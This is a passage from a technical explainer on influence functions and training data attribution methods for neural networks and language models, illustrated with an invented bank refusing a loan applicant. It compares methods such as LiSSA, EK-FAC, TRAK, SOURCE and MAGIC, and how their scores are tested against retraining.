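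Koh and Liang used two existing methods to get from these products to that vector. The first, conjugate gradients, is a standard method for solving large systems of equations. It searches for the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac12t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$. At the minimum, $Ht=v$, so $t$ is the required vector. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through all the training data, so with 100,000 loans, 100 steps require 10 million single-record products per applicant.

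The faster of the two, an algorithm called LiSSA that Agarwal and colleagues had developed, rests on a series from school algebra. For a number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$$

The matrix version starts with $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+(I-H)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At each step the analyst replaces $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly drawn record or a small batch. The analyst may first have to scale the loss down, because the series diverges if the curvature is too high. On 55,000 images of digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, so they computed fewer products than a single pass through the data requires.

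The series converges slowly where the loss is nearly flat. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the sum needs about 2,300 terms to reach 90% of the right value. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, and the analyst has to repeat them for every applicant.

*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) reduces the number of model evaluations per step from about four to three. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network. For common losses, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian minus a remainder that often shrinks as the network fits its training data better. It also never gives negative curvature. Work on iterative solvers continues, for example with the ASTRA algorithm in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

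### Damping

Even the Fisher matrix can be flat in some directions, which leaves it without an inverse. Analysts therefore use damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction and turns $H$ into $H+\lambda I$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for a small image classifier whose loss was still falling after 500,000 training steps. With the true Hessian, $\lambda$ must exceed the strongest downward curvature. Grosse and colleagues avoid that condition by starting from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the network's own curvature. For the language models they study, it equals the Fisher matrix.

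Damping makes the scores computable but also changes them. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the inverse contributes $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. The earlier model has occupations as its only features, and its 100,000 borrowers include 50,000 office workers and 1,000 fishers, with a default rate of 10% in both occupations. The curvature is 0.045 for the office workers' parameter and 0.0009 for the fishers'. Damping of 0.01 cuts the scores between office workers by 18% and the scores between fishers by 92%. One fisher's record then has 5 times as much influence among fishers as one office worker's record has among office workers, down from 50 times without damping.

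A logistic regression like this one needs no damping. In a network, though, damping could make records from a small group look less important than they are, because a few records add little curvature. An analyst who compares groups should therefore repeat the calculation with several values of the damping term $\lambda$.

Analysts have mostly chosen the damping term $\lambda$ by trial or by rule of thumb. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive it from the training run as $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, where $K$ is the number of training steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 10,000. Longer training gives the parameters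 more time to settle in the flat directions, so less damping is appropriate.

For a network, the damped score also measures something different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Grosse and colleagues describe it as approximating what happens if someone starts from the finished network and slightly changes the weight of one record, with a penalty for changing the network's other outputs or moving its parameters far. A bank that reports such scores is therefore describing a small adjustment to its current model, not the model it would have had without that loan.

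### A curvature matrix that is easy to invert

An analyst with many applicants can approximate the curvature once and reuse it for each of them. One way to do this is Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC. In a simple layer, the gradient for the weight connecting an input to an output is the input's value times the loss's sensitivity to that output. K-FAC therefore keeps one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the sensitivities vary together. It assumes that the inputs are independent of the sensitivities and that different layers don't interact.

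A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature table would have $10^{12}$ entries. The two K-FAC tables have a million entries each, and inverting both takes about $2\times10^9$ operations instead of $10^{18}$. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by taking directions from these tables and measuring the curvature along each one separately. For this layer it stores three million numbers. Programmers have to compute the sensitivities for labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, because using the real training labels gives a different and worse matrix.

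Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. Once they had fitted the tables, each new query took only a few matrix multiplications. In their tests, EK-FAC approximated the small adjustment about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. They held fixed the attention layers, which combine information from different words, so their scores miss any influence that passes through those layers' parameters.

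After that, the main expense was computing the training examples' gradients. Doing this for a language model's whole training corpus costs about as much as training the model, which meant millions of dollars in 2023. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. For some queries, they scored only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which excludes texts that are related in meaning but worded differently. For others, they searched a sample of about 10 million text sequences and compressed the queries' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and could be processed in one pass through the sample. A bank with 100,000 loans and a modest network can compute every gradient.

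### Shrinking the gradients

To reuse those gradients for the next applicant, the bank would have to store them. One gradient of the million-parameter network takes 4 megabytes, so the gradients for 100,000 loans take 400 gigabytes. For a language model with eight billion parameters, a single gradient takes 32 gigabytes.

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list of numbers. The influence score depends on dot products between gradients, which the projection approximately preserves. If each short list has $k$ numbers, the curvature matrix shrinks to $k$ by $k$, which an analyst can invert directly.

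*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression with the gradients as features. It then projects the gradients and averages the results over several trained networks. TRAK did as well as methods that train thousands of models and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

Park and colleagues' method is derived from a formula that corrects for leverage, but the final version omits the correction. According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), they found that the omission didn't make the scores less predictive. However, they measure predictiveness on random subsets of the training data, and such a test could easily miss errors in the scores of a few high-leverage records.

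An analyst can also run TRAK on a single trained network. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) did this for image generators, using projections of 25,472 numbers each. Storing a projection of that length for each of 100,000 loans would take about 10 gigabytes.

For large language models, the table of random numbers itself takes up too much memory. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) calculates that projecting the gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model down to about 4,000 numbers requires a table of 128 terabytes. The paper's method, LoGra, projects each layer's inputs and sensitivities separately, before they are combined into a gradient, which reduces the tables to about 1 gigabyte. On Llama 3 8B with a dataset of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as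 EK-FAC and used a fifth of the memory.

Projection discards information. Choe and colleagues defend this by comparing it with damping, which reduces the contribution of directions with little curvature, while a well-chosen projection removes them. If they are right, projection carries the same risk for small groups as damping.

Once the short gradients are stored, finding the top records for a new case is a similarity search, which existing databases can do quickly. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) designed the attribution measure in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* for use with such databases. They had to approximate a term that varies from record to record, because a standard search can't handle it.

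### Following the training run

All the methods so far start from the trained network. Other methods use the training run itself, so they work whether or not the run reached a minimum.

TracIn, from 2020, is the simplest. When training takes a step on a past loan, the step changes the loss on the applicant's case by roughly minus the learning rate times the product of the two gradients. The practical version adds up these products over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

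$$\sum_c\eta_c\,\nabla L(z,\theta_c)^{\top}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_c).$$

A positive total means that training on the loan lowered the loss on the case. The method needs no curvature matrix and is easy to program. But it ignores how later training steps can alter or undo earlier changes.

Unrolled differentiation does take account of it. If training uses record $i$ at step $k$ of $T$, the trace left in the final parameters is proportional to

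$$(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{k+1})\,g_i,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. In a direction with curvature 1, each later step multiplies the trace by 0.9, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it remains. In a direction with curvature 0.001, more than 99% remains. TracIn in effect sets all these factors to 1.

The calculation traditionally required every intermediate state of the network. Bae and colleagues knew of no exact application to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments, assumes that gradients and curvature are stable within each one, and applies EK-FAC to each segment. In their experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints and so required about six times as much computation as ordinary EK-FAC scores. SOURCE can also separate stages of training. If the bank first trained its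 network on loans from a national database and then on its own loans, SOURCE can estimate what a record from the first stage contributed.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) returned to the exact derivative with *MAGIC*, an algorithm that works backwards through training and recomputes most of the intermediate states instead of storing them. For one test case, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. With a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Unlike the other two methods, MAGIC has to start again for each case. Running it for 1,000 refused applicants on the same network and processor would take more than ten days.

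MAGIC's estimates are also more specific than TRAK's. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so the same data can produce different networks. TRAK's averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce. MAGIC holds these chance elements fixed and estimates how this particular network would have differed with different training data, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

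This approach requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a record's weight does not change the result erratically. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that many trajectory-based methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers almost always train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each step using earlier gradients. They derived a version for AdamW whose computation grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and tested it on models with up to a billion parameters.

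Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran MAGIC over all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter language model. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the algorithm worked backwards. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, far beyond what 32-bit numbers can hold, and almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Running MAGIC over windows of 100 steps worked on a somewhat larger model, but this gives no scores for data the model saw before the window. SOURCE exceeded their computing budget.

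### Choosing a method

Many banks would do best to use a logistic regression if it predicts repayment about as well as a network, because the exact formula then applies, with the correction for leverage.

Sometimes an analyst can treat a network as a logistic regression. Koh and Liang took a pretrained image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on photographs of dogs and fish. The frozen layers then only supply features. With 500 features and 100,000 records, direct inversion takes about 25 billion operations. This shortcut is sound when the developer trained only the last layer on the data in question. If the developer trained the whole network, last-layer scores can miss much of the influence, since Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

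| Situation | Suitable method | Access needed besides the training data | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex model on tabular data | Exact formula with leverage correction | Final model | Seconds for 50 parameters and 100,000 records |
| Network with only its last layer trained on the data | Exact formula for that layer | Final model | 25 billion operations for 500 features and 100,000 records |
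| Whole network, no record of training | EK-FAC with damping, or LiSSA for a few cases | Final model | EK-FAC: one curvature fit, then a gradient per record. LiSSA: often thousands of steps per case |
| Whole network with saved checkpoints | SOURCE | About six checkpoints, learning rates and step counts | About six times EK-FAC |
| Whole network, repeatable training, few cases | MAGIC | Starting parameters, order of the data and all settings | Three to five training runs per case |
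| Large language model | LoGra, or EK-FAC on part of the corpus | Final model | A gradient for every text searched. LoGra can reuse them for later cases |

Every method in the table needs the training records and the model's parameters. An outside auditor often has neither, and can only submit applications and observe the decisions. The auditor can't compute any of these scores without the parameters, because the scores depend on gradients. An auditor who has the model but not the records can compute the gradient for an applicant's case, but has no training gradients to compare it with.

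An auditor who gets the records but not the model could train a substitute. This works well for a regularised logistic regression, because the loss has a single minimum and training with the same data and settings will find it again. It is risky for a neural network. Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer and compared the resulting rankings of the same pieces of training data. The rank correlations were 0.09 at most. The most influential loans for the substitute may therefore be very different from those for the network used to refuse the applicant.

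The bank can make later checks easier by saving checkpoints, the learning rates, the random seed and the order of the training records. Six checkpoints of the million-parameter network take up 24 megabytes, and the rest adds little. If the bank discards these after training, an auditor who later obtains the model and the data can still use EK-FAC, but not SOURCE or MAGIC.

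## Checking influence scores against retraining

An influence score is a prediction that a bank can test by retraining its model. If a past loan has a score of +0.01, retraining without that loan should raise the loss on the applicant's case by about 0.01. Testing every score is impractical for a neural network, but the bank can test a sample. The results depend heavily on how the bank sets up the test, and researchers have argued since 2020 over whether poor results come from the scores or the tests.

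### Setting up the test

The bank first chooses which output to compare. Li and colleagues ranked training images by the exact effect of one training step on several outputs of their clothing classifier. Ranking by the effect on the loss gave the same order as ranking by the effect on the soft margin, which compares the correct class with all the other classes together. Ranking by the effect on the hard margin, which compares the correct class with only its closest rival, gave a very different order. The bank's model has only two classes, so the correct class has one rival and all three orders agree.

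The bank then chooses whether to remove a single loan or a random subset. Removing a single loan matches the applicant's question, but the effect may be too small to measure. Removing a subset has a larger effect, which the bank predicts by adding up the scores of the removed loans. Adding the scores assumes that the loans' effects don't depend on one another, which becomes less plausible as the subset grows.

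Retraining can start from new random parameters or from those of the trained model. Starting from the trained model takes much less compute, because a few per cent of the original training steps may be enough. Both starting points lead to the same parameters in a regularised logistic regression, but they can lead to different ones in a neural network.

The bank must also choose which random seeds to use for retraining. A seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order in which it processes the records. The bank can use fresh seeds and average the results to learn how the removal affects a typical training run. If it uses the original seed, it tries to repeat the run that produced the refusal, with one loan missing.

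Repeating a run is difficult because networks train on small batches of records, and deleting one loan moves every later loan up one place, which changes most batches. The bank can avoid this by leaving the deleted loan's place in its batch empty. But Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues warn in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training can be chaotic, so even a tiny change may give the network quite different parameters.

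Finally, the bank picks the loans to test, retrains the model, and correlates the predicted changes with the actual ones. It should include some loans from the top of the list and some chosen at random, because the scores can be accurate for one group and poor for the other. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual changes lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Both correlations would still be 1 if every score were half the true effect, so the bank should also compare the sizes of the predicted and actual changes.

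### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers who remove random subsets usually report the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For each subset, they add up the scores of the removed examples and retrain without those examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual changes after retraining, averaged over several test cases. An LDS of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order, while random guessing would give an LDS of about 0.

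In this invented example, a bank with 100,000 past loans removes five random subsets of 10,000:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Change in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 3 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The sums put subsets 2 and 3 in the wrong order, and also subsets 4 and 5. Four ranks are therefore off by one, and the usual formula gives

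$$1-\frac{6\times(0+1+1+1+1)}{5\times(5^2-1)}=0.8.$$

A low LDS doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are bad. If the bank retrains with fresh seeds, the loss on the applicant's case varies even when the data stay the same, and no score can predict that variation. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the subsets' true average effects, $N$ the standard deviation that chance adds to one retraining, and $m$ the number of retrainings that the bank averages for each subset. Even perfect scores would then have an expected correlation with the measured changes of only about

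$$r_{\max}=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+N^2/m}}.$$

This is the noise ceiling. To continue the invented example, suppose that $N$ is 0.04 and that the true effects of single loans have a standard deviation of 0.0002. If the effects add up, those of random subsets of 10,000 have a standard deviation of about 0.019. With one retraining per subset the ceiling is 0.43, so scores that reached 0.4 would be close to perfect. With 16 retrainings per subset it rises to 0.88. (The 0.8 above exceeds the ceiling of 0.43 by luck, which is easy with five subsets.)

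When the bank removes one loan at a time and retrains once for each, the ceiling on the correlation is much lower, at 0.005. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 170,000 retrainings for each loan tested. A study that reports a correlation near zero for single removals may therefore have bad scores, or its test may have been too noisy to judge them. Readers can tell which only if the study also reports how much the loss varies between retrainings when nothing is removed.

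### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. The networks sorted iris flowers into three species, using a dataset of 150 flowers. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed the most influential training flowers one at a time and retrained, starting from the already trained network. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a form of regularization, and 0.51 when it didn't. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 units to 50, and it was clearly lower in networks with eight layers than in shallow ones.

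The next experiment used larger networks that recognise handwritten digits, and removed the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. For the test digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the scores and the retraining results was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. For a digit with a middling loss, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.19.

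The small network also gave uneven results, with rank correlations for the highest-scoring training images ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test digit. The correlations were much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of the scores. Weight decay did not reliably help. In VGG13, another image network, the rank correlation for one colour photograph was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without.

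The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both test photographs. But when Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect anywhere near as large as 0.679. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence against the scores, because the retraining mostly measured the effect of training for longer.

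Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times with different random starting parameters. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlations, and suggested that the earlier result came from too few repetitions. This weakens the earlier result but doesn't cleanly refute it, because they retrained only the last layer and chose which flowers to remove by their loss. On larger datasets, their results agreed with those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation was significant only for a small network on handwritten digits, and it fell sharply as the networks grew.

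They also raised two objections to how researchers test the scores. The first is that rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. They showed two networks, each with a rank correlation of about 0.85, and the predicted changes were close to the actual ones in one network but far off in the other. This is a good reason to distrust high rank correlations, but it doesn't explain the low ones.

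Epifano and colleagues also object that retraining from the finished network may not approximate retraining from scratch. In a network trained on digits, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the parameters left the minimum where they had started. Basu and colleagues had compared the two kinds of retraining and found that they gave similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this for large datasets. They conclude that the tests are flawed but can't say where or why the tests go wrong, so their work doesn't settle how accurate the scores are in large networks.

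### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a more specific diagnosis. They split the difference between an influence score and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, because retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining the finished network
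- the proximity gap, because damping holds the parameters near their current values
- the non-convergence gap, because training stopped before the loss reached a minimum
- the linearization error, because the formula assumes a constant rate of change
- the solver error, because methods such as LiSSA solve the equations only approximately

They measured the parts in networks for several tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The first three parts were larger than the last two in every network, and at least ten times larger in most. The non-convergence gap was the largest part in a small language model trained for only ten passes over the data to avoid overfitting. All five parts were small in regularized logistic regression.

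The first three parts are differences between two questions and not mistakes in a calculation. Bae and colleagues therefore wrote down the question that the scores do answer, and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are at a minimum, and let $f(\theta,x_j)$ be the network's output for record $j$. For the full removal of record $i$, the function gives the parameters that minimise

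$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j),f(\hat\theta,x_j)\big)-\frac1nL(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data, the second rewards a worse fit to record $i$, and the third, the damping term, penalises changes to the parameters.

$D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_j(u)$ is the loss on record $j$ when the output is $u$, then

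$$D_j(u,v)=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(v)-\nabla\ell_j(v)^{\top}(u-v).$$

The Bregman divergence is the height of the loss at the new output $u$ above the tangent to the loss curve at the old output $v$. It is zero if the output stays the same. For half the squared error it equals $\frac12(u-v)^2$, so the network's old output replaces the record's label. Without the objective's second term, which represents the removal, the current parameters would already be optimal, so any change in them must come from the removal and not from unfinished training.

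The line through the origin that best fits (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 4) has a slope of 1.071. If training stopped early at a slope of 0.9, removing (2, 1) and then training to the end would change the slope by 0.4, to 1.3. But training to the end with all three points would have changed it by 0.171, so only 0.229 of the change comes from the removal. With no damping, the proximal Bregman response is $1.6/(14-4)=0.160$, and the influence function gives $1.6/14=0.114$. The gap between these two values is the leverage error.

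Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of the standard digit data and removed 20 random training images, one at a time. These are the rank correlations between the influence scores and the changes in test loss under each comparison:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
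| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 images, correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the scores may contain no information about the retraining from scratch tested in the first column. The effects may also be too small to detect with only one retraining per image for each network. The correlations in the last column are much harder to explain by chance, so the formula does estimate the quantity tested there fairly well.

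Many researchers have accepted this reinterpretation. Grosse and colleagues used the function as the target for their language-model scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, introduces it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula.

For a refused applicant, however, the new question is less useful than the old one, because it concerns a network that has already learned from the record. Bae and colleagues argue that answering the new question is enough to find influential or mislabelled records. Their claim is reasonable, but finding such records doesn't establish what caused the refusal.

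### Influence as a distribution over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing a record changes the probability of each network that training could produce, and that a good influence score should predict this change. They compared the predicted and actual effects of removing single records across many random seeds. The correlation was close to zero within individual runs, but the two agreed very well after averaging over the seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still works.

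Their predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run. But they prove that, as training continues with a shrinking learning rate, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows a non-convex loss but requires training to settle into a minimum fast enough, which may not happen if developers stop early. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training.

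A score for the average effect of removing a training point can also miss other important effects. In one example, an artificial regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An applicant near the bank's cut-off could lose a loan because of that extra variation.

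*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence through a hypothesis test. An observer sees only a network's loss on the applicant's case and tries to tell whether the network was trained with or without a given record. The record is influential if the observer can tell, and $\mu$ measures how well. When the losses with and without the record follow normal distributions with the same spread, $\mu$ is the difference between their means divided by their standard deviation. At a 5% false alarm rate, the observer can detect a record with $\mu=3$ in 91% of the networks trained with it. A typical loan in the invented bank has $\mu=0.0002/0.04=0.005$, so the observer would do almost no better than guessing.

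Computing $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE method estimates it from a single run by comparing gradients at many points during training. Panda and colleagues tested it by adding 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of an eight-billion-parameter language model. More than 60% of these instructions appeared in the top fifth of the f-INE ranking, compared with 44% for a method that averages the gradient comparisons. The f-INE scores also varied 64% less across three training runs.

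A score must be stable across runs to describe the training procedure, but a stable score can still be wrong. Finding planted instructions shows that the ranking is useful for cleaning data, but not that the size of $\mu$ matches what retraining would show for an ordinary record.

### Accuracy for the model that made the decision

An influence score can be accurate for the average over training runs but wrong for the particular network used to refuse the applicant, or the other way around.

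Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that influence functions predict averages over several networks better than results for a single network. They used influence scores to remove 5,000 harmful images from the training data of an image classifier. Choosing the images by their average scores over ten networks improved accuracy more than choosing them for each network by its own scores. This fits their explanation that, even with a fixed seed, removing data can send training to a different minimum, whereas an influence function only describes small movements around the current minimum.

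Methods that follow the training run estimate an example's effect on the individual network. Deng and colleagues tested them against same-run retraining, leaving one example out of a single training step and replaying all later steps. This is a narrower change than deleting a record, because most networks train on each record many times. The learning rate made a large difference. For a small network trained on digits, the rank correlation of their AdamW method was 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. For Llama 3.2 1B, a language model, it rose from 0.28 to 0.67 over the range they tried. The version that assumed plain gradient descent did worse in every setting, and its correlation for Llama never exceeded 0.33.

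Deng and colleagues trace most of the remaining error to the assumption that effects change at a constant rate. Each training step adds a little error, so scores are least accurate for examples the network saw early in a long run. They also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining, which had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. A bank could use such an estimate to mark the scores it shouldn't show to anyone.

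Lee and colleagues found the same limit with MAGIC's exact derivatives. After they clipped the numbers that had overflowed in the full training run, the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each. In a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps, based on 48 retrained subsets per window. In the smaller model, it was −0.08 over a window of 400 steps. That window also had smaller batches, so its length may not be the only cause of the low score.

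Even an exact derivative may not accurately predict the effect of changing the training data over thousands of training steps. A bank that retrains its network briefly each month on new loans might get reliable scores for the latest month's loans but not for the data used in earlier training.

Even the reliable scores describe only one training run, since the rankings of individual pieces of text barely agreed between runs. But in every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up a larger share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of pieces than of the data as a whole. Similarly, a bank might find that one kind of loan consistently matters, while the particular loans at the top of an applicant's list change with every run.

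### Tests on language models

Retraining without each example in turn is infeasible for most language models. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked whether influence scores identify the training sentences that taught a model a pattern or fact. They used up to 5.6 billion tokens of text and considered only test sentences that a model got right with those training sentences in its data and wrong without them.

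The results depended on the pattern. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found such sentences perfectly. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the figure was at most 35% with one collection of text and 26% with another.

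A high-scoring sentence may be relevant even if it lacks the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", and most of the other high-scoring sentences for grammar had a similar connection. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Such a list may correctly describe how the model learned, but a reader looking for the source of the fact will often not find it there. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed for each amount of training data, so the percentages could differ in another run.

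Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether the scores help to change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned four language models and used EK-FAC to find the examples that should most encourage or discourage declining to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubled their weight, and fine-tuned again with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted, and trying other weights didn't help.

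Keeping the same examples but rewriting their answers changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores had evidently picked out examples that matter, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting them. That failure may be partly because the scores predicted the probability of a set of model answers, while the test counted how often the models declined to answer.

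### Relying on a score for one person's case

If the model is a regularised logistic regression, the bank hardly has to rely on the influence scores. It can use them to pick the 100 loans most likely to matter, then retrain the model without each one in turn. Retraining has no noise in this setting, so comparing each retrained model with the original shows exactly what the missing loan contributed.

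With a neural network, the bank would have to run the test on the applicant's own case rather than rely on good results from other networks or other people. In the small digit network, results ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 when only the test image changed. The right test depends on what the bank wants to claim.

Suppose the bank claims that a certain loan makes refusal more likely whenever it trains a network on these data. To test this, it must retrain the network with new random seeds. If the predicted probability of default has a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs and the loan shifts the average by 0.02, the bank needs about 63 runs with the loan and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. At five minutes per run, this takes about ten and a half hours. Detecting an effect a hundredth as large would take 10,000 times as long.

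If the bank claims that a loan in the training data changed the decision of the network it actually used, it has to replay the original training run from the saved parameters, seed and batch order. It should first replay the run with all the data included. If that doesn't reproduce the original prediction, the bank can't attribute a difference in the next replay to the missing loan. If it does, a single replay without the loan shows whether the loan changed that network's decision, and the applicant no longer needs the influence score.

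The runs with nothing removed can show that the refusal depended partly on the seed. If the bank trains 20 networks on the same data with different seeds and 8 approve the applicant, no list of past loans fully explains the refusal.

The scores remain useful for deciding which of the 100,000 loans to test. The main danger is that an influential loan has a low score. To look for such loans, the bank can choose 300 low-scoring loans at random and replay the run without each one in turn. If the prediction never changes noticeably, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the low-scoring loans would change it noticeably if removed. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 loans, so even this result would not show that the applicant's list is complete.

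## Estimating the effect of a whole group's training data

An applicant may care less about the effect of any single past loan than about the effect of a whole group of them. For example, they may want to know whether the model would still have refused them if the bank had not used the records of borrowers under 25. A regulator could ask the same about records that the bank bought from a data broker. The usual way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to add up the influence scores of its records. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, made this up to 10 to 50 times faster, depending on the setting, by computing one gradient per group instead of one per record. But the faster method still computes a sum, which can be badly wrong even when every individual score is almost exact.

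### Ninety-nine loans and one parameter

Suppose that a model has a parameter $m$ that applies only to one group of borrowers. Training fits it to the group's $n$ records by squared loss with a ridge penalty, a form of regularization that pulls $m$ towards zero. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Training minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-m)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+\lambda}.$$

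With 99 records, 50 defaults and $\lambda=1$, the parameter $m$ is $50/100=0.5$. If the bank removes all 99 records, only the penalty acts on $m$, so $m$ falls to 0 and the model predicts no defaults in the group. The true change in $m$ is −0.5.

For the influence estimate, the gradient for record $i$ is $m-y_i$, and the Hessian of the total loss is $n+\lambda$. Since $\sum_i y_i=(n+\lambda)m$, the gradients add up to $nm-(n+\lambda)m=-\lambda m$. The estimated change is therefore

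$$-m\,\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}=-0.5\times\frac{1}{100}=-0.005,$$

which is too small by a factor of 100.

The estimates for individual examples are close to the actual changes. Removing one default has an estimated effect on $m$ of −0.005 and an actual effect of −0.00505. Removing one repayment has the same effect in the opposite direction. The estimates for the 50 defaults add up to −0.250 and those for the 49 repayments to +0.245, so the estimate for the whole group is −0.005.

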